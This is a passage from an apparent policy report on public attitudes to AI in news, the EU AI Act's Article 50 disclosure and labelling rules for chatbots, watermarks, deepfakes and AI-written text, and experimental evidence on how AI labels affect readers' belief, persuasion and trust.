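Europeans can be wary of government too. The Reuters Institute's *Most people want platforms (not governments) to be responsible for moderating content* draws on representative samples in eight countries, including Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom. Most respondents wanted online platforms, not governments, to be responsible for content policies, but they also wanted platforms to do more about false information.

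Distrust of government may still have lowered the American ratings. Fathom (2025) reports that only 35 percent of Americans trust the federal government to govern AI effectively, while 50 percent trust technology companies and 56 percent trust independent experts to do so. But in the 47-country survey, at least half of respondents in Italy, Spain, Ireland and Greece, as in the United States, had low confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public interest. None of these surveys asked about a ban on AI in journalism, so countries may still differ on that question.

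#### Proposing and rating

Americans also suggested bans when they were asked for their own ideas. Bans and limits together made up 13 percent of the proposals in the first survey, and both were among the most common of the 41 actions. The European share is unknown and may have been no higher. Bans fared worse only when a second group of Americans compared them with other options.

This is the best-supported explanation, because both groups lived in the same country and read the same stories. A ban is easy to think of, and someone filling in four boxes after each story doesn't need to consider who would lose from it. A rater sees the ban next to fact-checking and labelling, which address some of the same harms without restricting the useful applications.

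The second group was older and had a larger share of women, so differences between the samples may explain some of the gap. Asking Europeans to rate the same list would be a better test.

#### Lay people and professionals

Self-interest may have influenced whether the professionals in the European sample proposed that newsrooms abstain from using AI. A freelance writer who expects to lose work to AI has a reason to want this that an ordinary reader does not. A developer, if anything, has an interest in newsrooms using AI.

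This explanation is hard to test because Kieslich and colleagues don't report which groups proposed abstention. The American raters also showed some concern for journalists' jobs. They gave an average score of 5.42 to the proposal that publishers should not replace journalists with AI, though they disagreed considerably. Professional interests may have contributed to the European result, but there is little evidence that they did.

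### How a divisive proposal can have a high priority

In the list on bias and lack of diversity, "News publishers should limit the use of AI in journalism" had a priority of 2.62 out of 3, the fifth highest of 22 proposals. Its average agreement score of 5.54 looks like mild approval, but responses varied widely (standard deviation 2.22).

For example, if eight of 13 people rate a proposal 7 and the other five rate it 6, 4, 3, 2 and 1, the average is 5.54 and the standard deviation is 2.22, as in the study. Most of these people support the proposal completely, three oppose it, and only one mildly approves.

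Barnett and colleagues conclude that people consider the discussion important but disagree about the proposed action. That would be true if opponents also gave the proposal a high priority, but the published averages could also arise if its many supporters called it urgent and its few opponents did not.

Priority also varied more than agreement. Across the lists that proposed limits by publishers, priority ranged from 2.00 for addiction to 2.62 for bias, while agreement hardly changed. People may have a fairly settled view of whether newsrooms should restrict AI, but how urgent they find it may depend on the harm. Each proposal received few ratings, so chance could also explain some of the variation.

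### Who should act, according to larger surveys

Large surveys also show broad support for the most popular actions. In the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey, 88 percent of respondents wanted laws to prevent the spread of AI-generated misinformation, and 86 percent wanted news and social media companies to check facts more strictly. The same share wanted these companies to make AI-generated content recognisable.

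However, respondents could agree with all three statements, so their answers do not show which they would put first. A majority also supported each option for who should regulate AI: 76 percent supported international law, 71 percent joint regulation by industry and government, 69 percent regulation by national government, and 65 percent regulation by industry itself. Only 17 percent knew of any law or policy on AI in their own country, so some of those asking for laws may already have them.

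Results change when people have to choose a single answer. *Who should make sure people know how to verify news* (Eddy, Lipka and colleagues, 2026) reports on a representative Pew Research Center survey of 3,560 American adults from December 2025. In it, 44 percent said individuals themselves should be most responsible for making sure Americans know how to check whether news is accurate. News organisations came second with 22 percent, followed by schools and government with 9 percent each. Only 4 percent chose technology or social media companies.

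Individuals could hardly have come first in Barnett and colleagues' study, because the researchers asked about people or organisations that could take action and then removed proposals that policy could not implement. Pew also asked a narrower question, about the ability to check news rather than the harms of AI. Among Republicans and those leaning Republican, 52 percent chose individuals and 4 percent chose schools, compared with 37 percent and 14 percent among Democrats and those leaning Democratic.

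Wording affected the answers even within Pew's research. When a moderator asked focus groups who should be responsible for *teaching* media literacy, participants regularly named schools. In the survey, 79 percent of Americans were at least somewhat confident that they could check a news story themselves, but only about a quarter had that confidence in other people. Many therefore seem to hold individuals responsible for checking news while doubting that most can do it.

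Other surveys asked about blame rather than a duty to fix the problem. The American Press Institute reports that 66 percent of American teenagers and adults thought politicians bore a great deal or quite a bit of responsibility for spreading misinformation, compared with 55 percent for social media companies and 35 percent for local news. So although raters gave high priority to publishers' fact-checking, they did not necessarily blame publishers for the problem. People may turn to publishers because checking facts is already part of a publisher's job.

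It is less clear how far the public holds platforms responsible. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* (2026) reports that 12 percent of the 1,000 American adults surveyed ranked the platform as most responsible for harmful AI-generated political content. But another 32 percent ranked it second out of four, so the title overstates how far people excuse platforms. In a December 2024 survey by Gallup and the Telescope Foundation, cited in EMARKETER's *US adults think businesses have a responsibility over safe AI use*, 68 percent of American adults said government and businesses share responsibility for preventing the spread of false information through AI.

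British audiences similarly expect more than one party to act. In Ipsos' *Generative AI and Audiences*, based on a survey of 2,000 adults, 63 percent looked to government and independent regulators to govern AI, but people still held media brands directly responsible for how they use it. In BBC and Ipsos' *Trusted News*, 35 percent of British adults agreed that the news source should be held responsible for errors in AI-generated news, even though an AI assistant may have introduced the errors when summarising an accurate article.

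## What does the law require of AI-made news?

Article 50 of the AI Act is the EU's main rule on telling people that AI made or altered what they are reading, watching or hearing. It has applied since 2 August 2026. The labelling duty that researchers asked about in the 2023 European survey was the draft version of this rule, then numbered Article 52.

Article 50 regulates disclosure. It does not require AI-made news to be true or stop a newsroom from using generative AI for any task or subject. Most of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means, and it could reject any of the Commission's interpretations.

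### Who has to comply

The Act divides responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and offers it under its own name, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. A deployer uses an AI system professionally and decides what to use it for.

A newspaper whose editors use a chatbot to help write about current events is therefore a deployer. Its reporters are not separate deployers, and the newspaper remains responsible when a freelancer operates the tool on its behalf. If the newspaper develops its own chatbot and runs it under its own name, it is also a provider. Publishers outside the EU must also comply if they expect people in the EU to see the AI-made content. The European Commission considers posting a deepfake on the open internet enough to meet this condition.

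Individuals have no labelling duty when they act in a purely personal, non-professional capacity. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes for themselves and spread them on social media. This is a considerable gap, since a forged video of a politician can do the same damage whether a company or a teenager made it. Other laws may still apply to the teenager, and the company that supplied the software must still ensure that it marks the video in a way computers can detect.

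Article 50 also places no duty on online platforms and broadcasters when they only pass on content that others made. The Commission encourages them to keep existing labels and marks, but the Act does not require it.

### The four duties that affect news

| Duty | Who must comply | Main exception | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell people they are dealing with an AI system | Providers | This is already obvious | 2 August 2026 |
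| Mark AI output in a machine-readable way | Providers | The system only helps with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's material | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Disclose deepfakes | Deployers | Lighter disclosure for evident art, satire and fiction | 2 August 2026 |
| Disclose AI-made text on matters of public interest | Deployers | A human has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility | 2 August 2026 |

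All four also have exceptions for certain uses in law enforcement. Article 50 contains a further duty concerning systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits, but this duty has little to do with news.

#### Chatbots

Providers must design chatbots so that people know by the start of the conversation that they are talking to software. They do not have to do this where a reasonably well-informed and observant person would already know.

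This does little about the errors that the EBU and BBC counted in AI assistants' answers, because a chatbot that identifies itself can still misquote a broadcaster. The duty to disclose AI-made text doesn't apply to such an answer, because the European Commission does not consider a news summary published if only the person who asked for it can see it. The same summary would count as published if a newspaper put it on its website.

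#### Machine-readable marks

Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can detect where it came from. Readers usually can't see the mark. The Act requires the marking technique to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", but does not specify which technique to use.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026) is more specific. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. Providers that sign agree to put two marks on images, audio, video and documents in formats that can carry extra data. These are digitally signed metadata, which is information stored with the file, and a watermark, which is an imperceptible signal in the content itself.

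Plain text such as a chatbot's answer can't carry metadata, so a watermark alone is enough. Text shorter than 200 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or roughly 150 English words, doesn't need one, so a news alert or a short social media post can go out unmarked.

Providers that sign must also supply a tool for detecting their marks. Journalists and fact-checkers get unlimited free checks. For text watermarks, which are less reliable, providers may restrict the tool to verified experts, but journalists count as experts. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together. Until then, a fact-checker who doesn't know which program made a picture may have to try several detectors. The code cannot determine how well marks survive editing and deliberate removal, which depends on the technology.

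#### Deepfakes

Under the Act, a deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video content that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would wrongly appear authentic or truthful. Deployers must disclose it in a way people can see or hear without special tools, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

The European Commission interprets the definition of a deepfake broadly. It covers people and events that could plausibly exist or have existed, even if they are not real, and it applies even if the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. Deployers must also consider everyone they can reasonably expect to see the content, including children and older people, rather than just an average viewer. Cloned voices of a newspaper podcast's regular presenters would be a deepfake, but a picture of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower would not.

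Minor edits such as colour correction or noise reduction usually don't turn a recording or photograph into a deepfake. The Commission accepts a background replaced for clearly aesthetic reasons in an advertisement, but it is stricter about journalism, where substantial AI editing of a photograph's background can mislead people about what happened.

Evident satire, art and fiction still need disclosure, but in a form that does not spoil the work, which for a film could be a notice in the opening credits. News reporting does not qualify for this lighter treatment. If a deepfake is meant both to inform and to amuse, the Commission wants the standard label.

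The European Commission's code also requires the label to show the letters "AI". Signatories can use a free EU icon that adds "generated" or "modified". When the Commission tested designs with users in several EU countries, the versions with an explicit word were clearer. The label must be on the image itself or appear to be on it. On a video, it must appear at the start and again at least after every interruption, such as an advertising break. Sound-only deepfakes need a short spoken notice or, if it has been explained enough to the public, a recognisable sound. A notice that appears only in the terms of use would not satisfy the Act.

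#### Text on matters of public interest

Deployers must also disclose that text is AI-generated or AI-manipulated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. Text counts as published if a fairly large number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. It can inform the public by conveying opinions as well as facts.

The European Commission counts politics, public services, the courts, security, health, the environment and consumer safety as matters of public interest. It also includes any economic, scientific or cultural development that may be a relevant subject of public debate. Its examples include an AI-written summary of a journalist's article about a town council decision and a lifestyle website's article on how various diets affect a disease. The rule does not cover fantasy novels or most advertising copy.

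### The editorial exemption

Much of the AI-assisted text in ordinary newspapers will not need a label. The duty to disclose AI-made text does not apply if the text has "undergone a process of human review or editorial control" and "a natural or legal person" holds editorial responsibility for its publication. A legal person is an organisation, such as a publishing company.

The exemption applies only to text, so a publisher must label a deepfake even if an editor has checked everything about it, approved it and accepted full responsibility.

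Under the European Commission's guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text. Editorial control means that a responsible editor has the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and uses it. Either is enough, but both include checking facts. Correcting grammar does not qualify, and neither does quick approval by someone who has not engaged with the content, a check by another AI system, or a written policy that nobody follows. If software makes substantive changes to an article after an editor signs it off, the exemption no longer applies.

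Editorial responsibility means ultimate legal responsibility for publication. The Commission expects publishers to make it easy to find the identity and contact details of the responsible person, organisation or office.

The European Commission's code lets established media organisations rely on their existing procedures and professional standards. Other signatories must have a policy that names the person or organisation responsible and describes the staff and procedures for reviewing text. They do not have to document the review of each article.

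Enforcement can be difficult because a written policy alone does not earn the exemption, but the code does not require records that would show whether an editor actually checked a particular story. An authority could still look at whether one editor supposedly reviewed 300 articles in a day, or whether obvious errors were published. It would have more trouble judging a newsroom where hurried editors check some facts and miss others.

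The exemption makes sense because once a publisher has checked a text and accepted responsibility for it, readers know whom to hold accountable, whatever tool produced the first draft. It also means that publishers don't have to label every article in which a reporter used AI to improve a paragraph. But some readers want to know whether AI wrote the news even when an editor has checked it, and Article 50 gives them no right to that information.

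One passage in the code could mislead publishers about which text needs a label. It describes this text as having no human review or editorial control *and* no one who holds editorial responsibility for it. Read literally, that would excuse a publisher that met only one of the conditions. The Act requires both for an exemption, as the guidelines confirm, so a publisher that accepts responsibility for an unchecked article must still label it.

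### Applying the rules to four cases

#### A chatbot draft that an editor revises and signs

Suppose a reporter asks a chatbot to draft an article about a new hospital. An editor checks the figures, rewrites two paragraphs and approves the article, and the newspaper takes legal responsibility for it. The newspaper does not have to label the article as AI-made.

The outcome would change if the editor corrected only the spelling, or if the newspaper's website later used AI to shorten the article for mobile readers and nobody checked the new version. A separate AI summary at the top of the page needs its own review, even if a journalist wrote the article below it without any AI. The company behind the chatbot had to mark the original draft regardless of what the newspaper did.

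#### An automatic match report that nobody reviews

If a local news site uses a language model to turn football results into short reports and publishes them without human review, the exemption does not apply. The legal requirement then depends only on whether football is a matter of public interest.

The European Commission does not include sport in its list. A routine report on a 2–1 win in a regional league is hard to describe as a subject of public debate, but a report that mentions crowd violence, racist abuse or a publicly funded stadium is much closer to one. Because the software can't reliably distinguish these cases, it is safest for the publisher to label every report. Older software that only inserts scores into fixed sentences may not count as AI, since the Act does not cover simple rule-based automation.

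#### A synthetic war photograph

A realistic AI-generated picture of a bombed street, used by a news site to illustrate an article about a war, is a deepfake if readers could take it for a real photograph. This applies even if the street and the bombing are invented, as long as both are plausible. The site must then label the picture visibly, even if an editor approved it. A cartoon of the same scene would probably not need a label, because readers would not mistake it for a photograph.

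If someone else made the picture and the news site published it believing it was real, Article 50 does not require the site to label it, though journalistic ethics or national media law might. The site is not the deployer because it did not use AI to create the picture. The person who made the picture must label it if they acted professionally, but not if they posted it from a personal account for purely personal reasons.

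The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, may help with such images. To reduce systemic risks, the largest platforms and search engines may take measures such as prominently marking deceptive images, audio and video. This measure covers fakes made with any tool, including ordinary photo-editing software.

#### An anonymous site with no editor

A website publishes dozens of AI-written articles a day about EU politics and earns regular income from advertising. It names no owner, and nobody checks the articles. The income makes the activity professional, and EU politics is clearly a matter of public interest, so the operator must label every article. Even if the operator checked the facts, staying anonymous would conflict with the European Commission's expectation that readers can find out who is responsible.

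The duty is much clearer here than for the newspaper, but much harder to enforce. An authority has to find the operator, who may live outside the EU, before it can impose a fine. Article 50 also does not stop an operator who complies from publishing false stories under an "AI" label. The European Commission's code describes the label as information about where content came from, not how trustworthy it is.

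### When the duties began

The start dates changed shortly before the duties took effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July, amended the AI Act to give providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 four more months to introduce machine-readable marks. Article 111(4), which *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, set the new deadline at 2 December. A company that launched a new image generator in September still had to mark its output from the first day.

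The extension did not affect publishers. Since 2 August, they have had to disclose deepfakes and unreviewed AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Deepfakes made before that date do not need a label. For text, the publication date also matters, so an article that a chatbot wrote in July needs a label if a site published it in August without review.

Publishers had little time to study the Commission's interpretation. The European Commission (2026) approved the content of the guidelines on 20 July, 13 days before the duties began, and postponed formal adoption until every language version was ready.

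The extra time for providers ran out on 2 December, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. On the same day, a ban took effect on AI systems that create realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that create child sexual abuse material. It protects journalists and politicians from one kind of deepfake that a label would not remedy, though it was not written for the news.

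### Who has signed the code

The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories on 18 November, up from about 190 at the end of July. Of these, 103 had signed the part on machine-readable marks, 219 had signed the part on visible labels, and some had signed both. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Anthropic had signed the part on marks. Of the four companies whose assistants the EBU and BBC tested, only Perplexity was not on the list.

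*The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also explained by August how it would mark text from its chatbot Claude. Announcing a method does not by itself satisfy the Act, which also requires the marks to be detectable.

Most of the organisations that signed the part on labels are advertising agencies, consultancies, technology firms and other businesses. The few news publishers include Delfi, 15min and Lrytas in Lithuania and Dimokratia in Greece. Other publishers may see little to gain from signing, since an established newsroom that reviews its text can already rely on the exemption.

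Organisations that have not signed the code must still obey the Act. The European Commission expects them to show that they comply in other ways, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. Signing does not give an organisation immunity. Authorities will focus on whether signatories have kept their commitments, and may take those commitments into account when setting a fine.

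The Commission has also lost a power to replace the code with binding common rules if it found the code inadequate. The European Union's amending regulation removed this power as unnecessary, although the Commission's July guidelines still mention it. The change has had little immediate effect, because the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have both judged the code adequate. But if the code works badly in practice, making its details compulsory would now be harder.

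### Enforcement and fines

National market surveillance authorities, which check that products comply with EU rules, oversee most deployers. They would decide whether a newspaper should have labelled an article. The Commission's AI Office oversees AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, made the underlying model. It also oversees AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, with some exceptions.

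A single complaint can therefore involve two authorities. If a newspaper publishes an unlabelled deepfake that it made with a large AI company's image generator, the national authority deals with the newspaper. If the image generator also failed to mark the picture, the AI Office handles that failure. Under the European Union's regulation, a national authority can ask the AI Office to act and should hear within four months whether it will.

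Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation, including a reader, can complain, and authorities can also open investigations on their own initiative. It is less certain whether they have the capacity to do so. The amending regulation cites delays in setting up national authorities as one reason for postponing the Act's rules on high-risk AI, but the labelling duties began on schedule even though they depend largely on the same authorities.

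These arrangements could also worry journalists, many of whom object to governments defining journalism. An official applying the exemption in Article 50 may have to decide whether an editor's review was substantial or superficial, although the article does not require officials to decide who is a journalist. Under the European Commission's code, the commitment on editorial review must not affect media freedom, editorial independence or the protection of sources. The courts have not yet defined how closely an authority may examine a newsroom's work.

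Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is *lower*:

| Company | 3% of annual turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Large media group with €1 billion turnover | €30 million | €30 million |
| Small publisher with €2 million turnover | €60,000 | €60,000 |
| One-person content site with €50,000 turnover | €1,500 | €1,500 |

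The lower limit protects struggling local newspapers from ruinous fines, but it also means that a small site producing large amounts of unlabelled text risks very little, even if an authority finds its owner. The actual fine depends on factors such as how serious the violation was, how long it lasted and whether it was deliberate.

### Labels and copyright

In 2023, content creators emphasised copyright more than any other remedy, but Article 50 does almost nothing to provide it. A label does not give permission to use another person's work. The European Commission notes that deployers who put protected material into a deepfake must still comply with copyright and trademark law, and that people whose face or voice appears in one keep their rights under data protection and personality law. The label also does not affect whether the deepfake itself can be protected by copyright.

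The larger dispute is over the articles, photographs and drawings that companies use to train their models. A separate EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models, the kind that underlie most chatbots, has a chapter on copyright. According to Uuk, companies that sign agree, among other commitments, to publish information about the crawlers they use to collect material from websites and how these work with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. The AI Office discussed this commitment with signatories in July 2026.

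Such information can help a newspaper keep its articles out of future training data if crawlers obey the site's robots.txt file. It doesn't compensate the newspaper for articles that companies have already collected. It helps a freelance illustrator even less, because only a site's operator can edit this file, and the illustrator's drawings usually appear on other people's sites.

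## Does labelling AI-made news work?

More than half of the people in each group of the 2023 European survey expected a labelling law to do at least some good. Kieslich and colleagues had asked whether such a duty would change participants' stories, and sorted the answers by how effective they expected it to be:

| Expected effect | Content creators | Technology developers | News consumers |
|---|---|---|---|
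| High | 34% | 44% | 39% |
| Partial | 18% | 18% | 27% |
| None | 29% | 18% | 15% |

The remaining participants were unsure, expected only a small effect, thought the story would change but end the same way, or saw no connection between the duty and their story. Content creators look the most sceptical, but the groups were small. Eleven creators (29 percent) expected no effect, as did five consumers (15 percent).

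Those who were optimistic about labels were mostly thinking of fakes. They thought labels would help readers recognise machine-made content and examine it more carefully, and some said the events in their story could never have happened if the content had been labelled.

Sceptics doubted that readers would notice or care. Several compared labels to the warnings on cigarette packets, which smokers get used to. Others thought the authorities could not enforce the labelling duty, malicious people would ignore it, or publishers would keep using AI because it is much cheaper than paying writers.

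Researchers can use experiments to test the doubts about readers. The doubts about enforcement and malice are harder to test this way because the researchers attach the labels themselves, so even a very good result would only show what labels do once someone has applied them.

### Rating stories with and without the law

Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos tried to quantify such expectations in *Simulating Policy Impacts*. They had GPT-4 write three stories about each of the fifty harms from the European survey. They gave it the text of Article 50 and told it to rewrite each story as if the law were in force. GPT-4 could not reliably write about 11 of the harms, including discrimination and freedom of expression, which left 117 pairs of stories.

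The researchers recruited 234 Americans, who each rated three pairs, so every pair had six raters. Half of the raters saw the version with the law first. On average, they gave the original stories 3.66 out of 5 for severity, and the rewritten ones 0.38 less. They also thought the harm would affect somewhat fewer people under the law, by 0.23 points on a similar scale. The change in severity varied by theme:

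| Theme | Change in severity under the law |
|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | −0.72 |
| Labour | −0.63 |
| Political | −0.56 |
| Well-being | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.36 |
| Media quality | −0.34 |
| Social cohesion, security, education | No significant change |

These figures measure what people believe about a story, not the law's actual effects. GPT-4 wrote the second version of each story, including how well the law worked in it. In one pair, a fabricated scandal forces a political candidate out of a race. In the rewritten version, the article carries an AI label and readers all pay attention to the fact-checks. Raters can reasonably find that version less severe, but their ratings don't show whether real readers would respond that way.

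In another story, a reader named Mary feels trapped in partisan news. Once the law requires labels, she questions what she reads and looks for articles by human authors with opposing arguments. Severity fell by 2 points, from 4.67. The sceptics in the European survey would expect Mary to ignore the label.

The copyright result is the clearest reason for caution. Copyright showed the largest improvement of any theme, although Article 50 does almost nothing for it, and the result came from only three pairs of stories.

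The researchers present their method as a cheap way to explore policies before paying for experiments or pilot programmes. It could not replace an experiment with real labels, but it improved on the European survey in one respect, because raters compared the same harm with and without a law instead of giving a general opinion.

### Do labels change what people believe?

Several large experiments have shown people the same material with and without an AI label. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) used news headlines. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) used a full article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC web page. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) used a short argument for a policy.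 *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) used social media posts with pictures.

| Experiment | Participants | Main effect of the AI label |
|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi, first experiment | 1,976 Americans | Ratings of accuracy and willingness to share fell by 2.66 percentage points |
| Wang and colleagues | 3,861 British adults | Perceived accuracy fell by 0.16 points on a 5-point scale |
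| Gallegos and colleagues | 1,601 Americans | No significant change in persuasion, perceived accuracy or willingness to share |
| Höltervennhoff and colleagues | 1,354 people in the US and EU | Participants correctly rejected 84.9% of false claims with AI-made pictures, up from 82.1% |

The effects are all small. For comparison, labelling false headlines as "false" lowered ratings by 9.33 percentage points in Altay and Gilardi's experiment, more than three times as much as the AI label did.

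The AI label also lowered ratings of true headlines about as much as ratings of false ones, so it did not improve discernment, the gap between people's belief in true items and their belief in false ones. If a label makes readers doubt everything that carries it, it reduces belief in accurate news as well as in misinformation.

In the experiment with pictures, labels even made participants slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Höltervennhoff and colleagues used false claims from fact-checking websites, such as a post about a migrant mob storming a hospital in Birmingham, and true claims with AI-made pictures, such as a post announcing that Lady Gaga would appear in the second season of *Wednesday*. When labels were present, participants rejected more of the false claims with AI-made pictures. But they also doubted more of the true claims with AI-made pictures and believed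 more of the false claims with real photographs.

Participants' ability to tell true claims from false ones was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, on a scale where zero means guessing. The difference only just reached statistical significance, so it is weak evidence that labels do harm, though it counts against the hope that they make people think harder about whether a claim is true. Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating "AI-generated" as a sign of falsehood and the absence of a label as a sign of truth.

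#### What readers think the label means

Altay and Gilardi ran a second experiment with 3,003 Americans and Britons to find out why people doubt labelled headlines. Some participants read that "AI-generated" meant a journalist had written the article and AI had only improved its style. Others read that AI had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. In both groups, the label no longer had a significant effect on ratings.

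A third group read that AI had chosen the topic and written the whole article. Their ratings fell about as much as those of people who saw the label without an explanation, so people who see only the label seem to assume that no human was involved.

That assumption will often be close to the truth for text, because Article 50 includes an editorial exemption. It is less fair to a newspaper that voluntarily labels an article its editors have checked. It can also mislead readers about pictures, which the exemption doesn't cover.

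The penalty may also shrink as people get used to AI. Wang and colleagues gave half of their participants a short, neutral explanation of generative AI before the article. Their estimates imply that the label lowered perceived accuracy by about 0.24 points among people who had not read the explanation and about 0.08 among those who had. They ran the survey in mid-2024, when many British adults had heard little about the technology. All four experiments took place between August 2023 and April 2025, so they can't show how readers react now that AI is far more familiar.

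#### Persuasion

People can trust an article a little less and still be persuaded by it. In the British experiment, the label lowered perceived accuracy and slightly reduced interest in universal basic income, but it did not change support for the policy.

Gallegos and colleagues tested persuasion more directly. They asked people for their views on one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then showed them a GPT-4o-written message supporting it. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and named no author to the rest. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed this by 0.11 points compared with no label, and the margin of error rules out an effect of more than about 2 points in either direction.

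About 95 percent of participants shown the AI label believed it, so they had not overlooked it. This answers one objection from the European survey but does not help the case for labels, because a good argument can still persuade people who notice a label and believe it.

The design may have favoured the AI, because the label described it as an expert. The researchers also chose policies on which few people hold firm views. The review *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes other experiments with different results. In one, people found arguments significantly less persuasive when the label named an AI rather than a human as the author. In another, disclosure hardly weakened messages that matched the reader's personality.

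Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. An argument labelled as AI-written may be less persuasive than the same argument attributed to a human expert. But laws such as the AI Act don't require human authors to label their work, so it is more useful to compare the AI label with no label. Gallegos and colleagues also make this point, and in their experiment this comparison showed the smallest difference.

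### Does the wording matter?

Most of the labels in these experiments described only where the content came from. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues compared several kinds of label on AI-made pictures and found that labels generally reduced belief. But every picture was misleading, so the experiment could not show whether the labels would also make people doubt true claims.

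Höltervennhoff and colleagues describe work by Ziv Epstein and colleagues in which participants took "AI generated" to describe how something was made, but took "deepfake" and "manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them.

*Unspectacular Feed* (2026), which reviews research on labels, reports that labels stating only that a post was AI-made had little effect on whether people intended to engage with misleading posts. Labels that warned of harm, with or without stating the AI origin, were better at discouraging people from sharing misinformation. Altay and Gilardi draw a similar conclusion from their results and recommend labelling false AI-made content as false.

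Before content can be labelled false, a fact-checker must establish that it is, which may take days, and people may dispute the verdict. A publisher already knows whether it used AI, so it can attach an origin label immediately. The EU's labels describe only origin, which makes them easier to apply but less useful against misinformation.

### When people know that a video is fake

A warning about a deepfake has a stronger effect than a label on a headline, but many people still rely on what they saw in the video. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own videos so that nobody could have seen them before. One appeared to show a local official admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe, and the other a vegan influencer confessing that she had eaten meat.

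Some participants first read that the video "has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Afterwards, all of them said whether they thought the person was guilty and why. These are the shares who thought so and gave the video as a reason:

| Experiment | Participants in the whole experiment | Deepfake without a warning | Deepfake with a specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: official | 175 | Not tested | 53.3% |
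| 2: official | 275 | 86.5% | 47.1% |
| 3: influencer | 223 | 87.5% | 56.0% |

In the two experiments about the official, other participants watched a version in which background noise drowned out the confession. Only 10 to 12 percent of them found him guilty because of the video. The warning therefore reduced the deepfake's influence considerably but left much of it in place.

Clark and Lewandowsky looked separately at participants who had seen a warning and said the video was a deepfake. Between 45 and 54 percent of them still used its content to conclude that the person was guilty, so disbelief in the warning does not fully explain the video's influence.

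These percentages probably overstate what would happen with a real politician. The official and the influencer were fictional, and participants knew almost nothing else about them. Some may have accepted the confession as part of a story, a possibility the researchers say they cannot rule out. The groups that watched a deepfake after a specific warning were also small, with between 34 and 75 people in each. On the other hand, the warning was a full sentence shown before the video, so it was harder to miss than a small icon in a corner.

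A larger experiment with about 1,000 participants, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, similarly found that a warning made participants much more likely to think a video was fake but had a weaker effect on how reliable they found its information. Participants also rated the information as more reliable when the researchers presented the witness in the video as credible, although they were no less likely to think the video was a deepfake.

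False warnings can do damage too. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that the genuine video of the official was a deepfake, the share who found him guilty because of the video fell from 89.7 to 65.8 percent. A politician caught on a real recording could benefit from the same doubt by calling the recording fake. Researchers call this benefit the liar's dividend.

Some participants read only a general warning that deepfakes exist. It made them less likely to find the official guilty, even when the video was genuine, but no more likely to think the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend avoiding general warnings because they could make people distrust all video.

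### What disclosure costs a publisher

Labels can also affect how readers see the news organisation. Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon tested this with full news articles in the United States. People trusted the articles less when a label said AI had generated them, but did not find them less accurate or less fair. Altay and Gilardi put the drop in trust at about 3.6 percentage points. The drop was much smaller when the article listed the sources the AI had used.

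More detail does not always help. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research on disclosures that covered how a news organisation used AI, who supervised it and who was accountable. These disclosures led more people to check the sources, but they also reduced trust and subscriptions. Participants had nevertheless said they preferred detailed disclosures. A list of sources may work better because readers can use it to check the story, while a long account of the process mainly draws their attention to the AI.

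The same review describes an experiment by Li and Lu in which people reacted better to AI-made news pictures when the publisher said it used them to protect someone's privacy rather than to save money. Even so, they trusted the organisation less than when it used photographs.

Politics seems to be the most sensitive subject. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) summarises an experiment in which people found news with an AI label less credible whether or not it was political, but were less willing to share it only if it was political. In another study, people trusted trained journalists more than outlets that produce news with AI, and the difference was larger for political news than for entertainment.

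The distrust seems to fall mainly on the labelled article and the organisation that published it, and there is little sign that it spreads to news in general. In both of Altay and Gilardi's experiments, seeing AI labels did not significantly change trust in the news or in journalists. In the British experiment, a label also did not make people more worried about online misinformation.

That gives publishers a reason not to disclose their use of AI. A newspaper that discloses it may lose some trust and perhaps some subscribers, while a competitor that uses the same software and says nothing loses none unless someone finds out. A disclosure law that applied to every publisher could remove this advantage if authorities enforced it. Article 50 does this only for content outside the editorial exemption.

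### When most AI-made posts have no label

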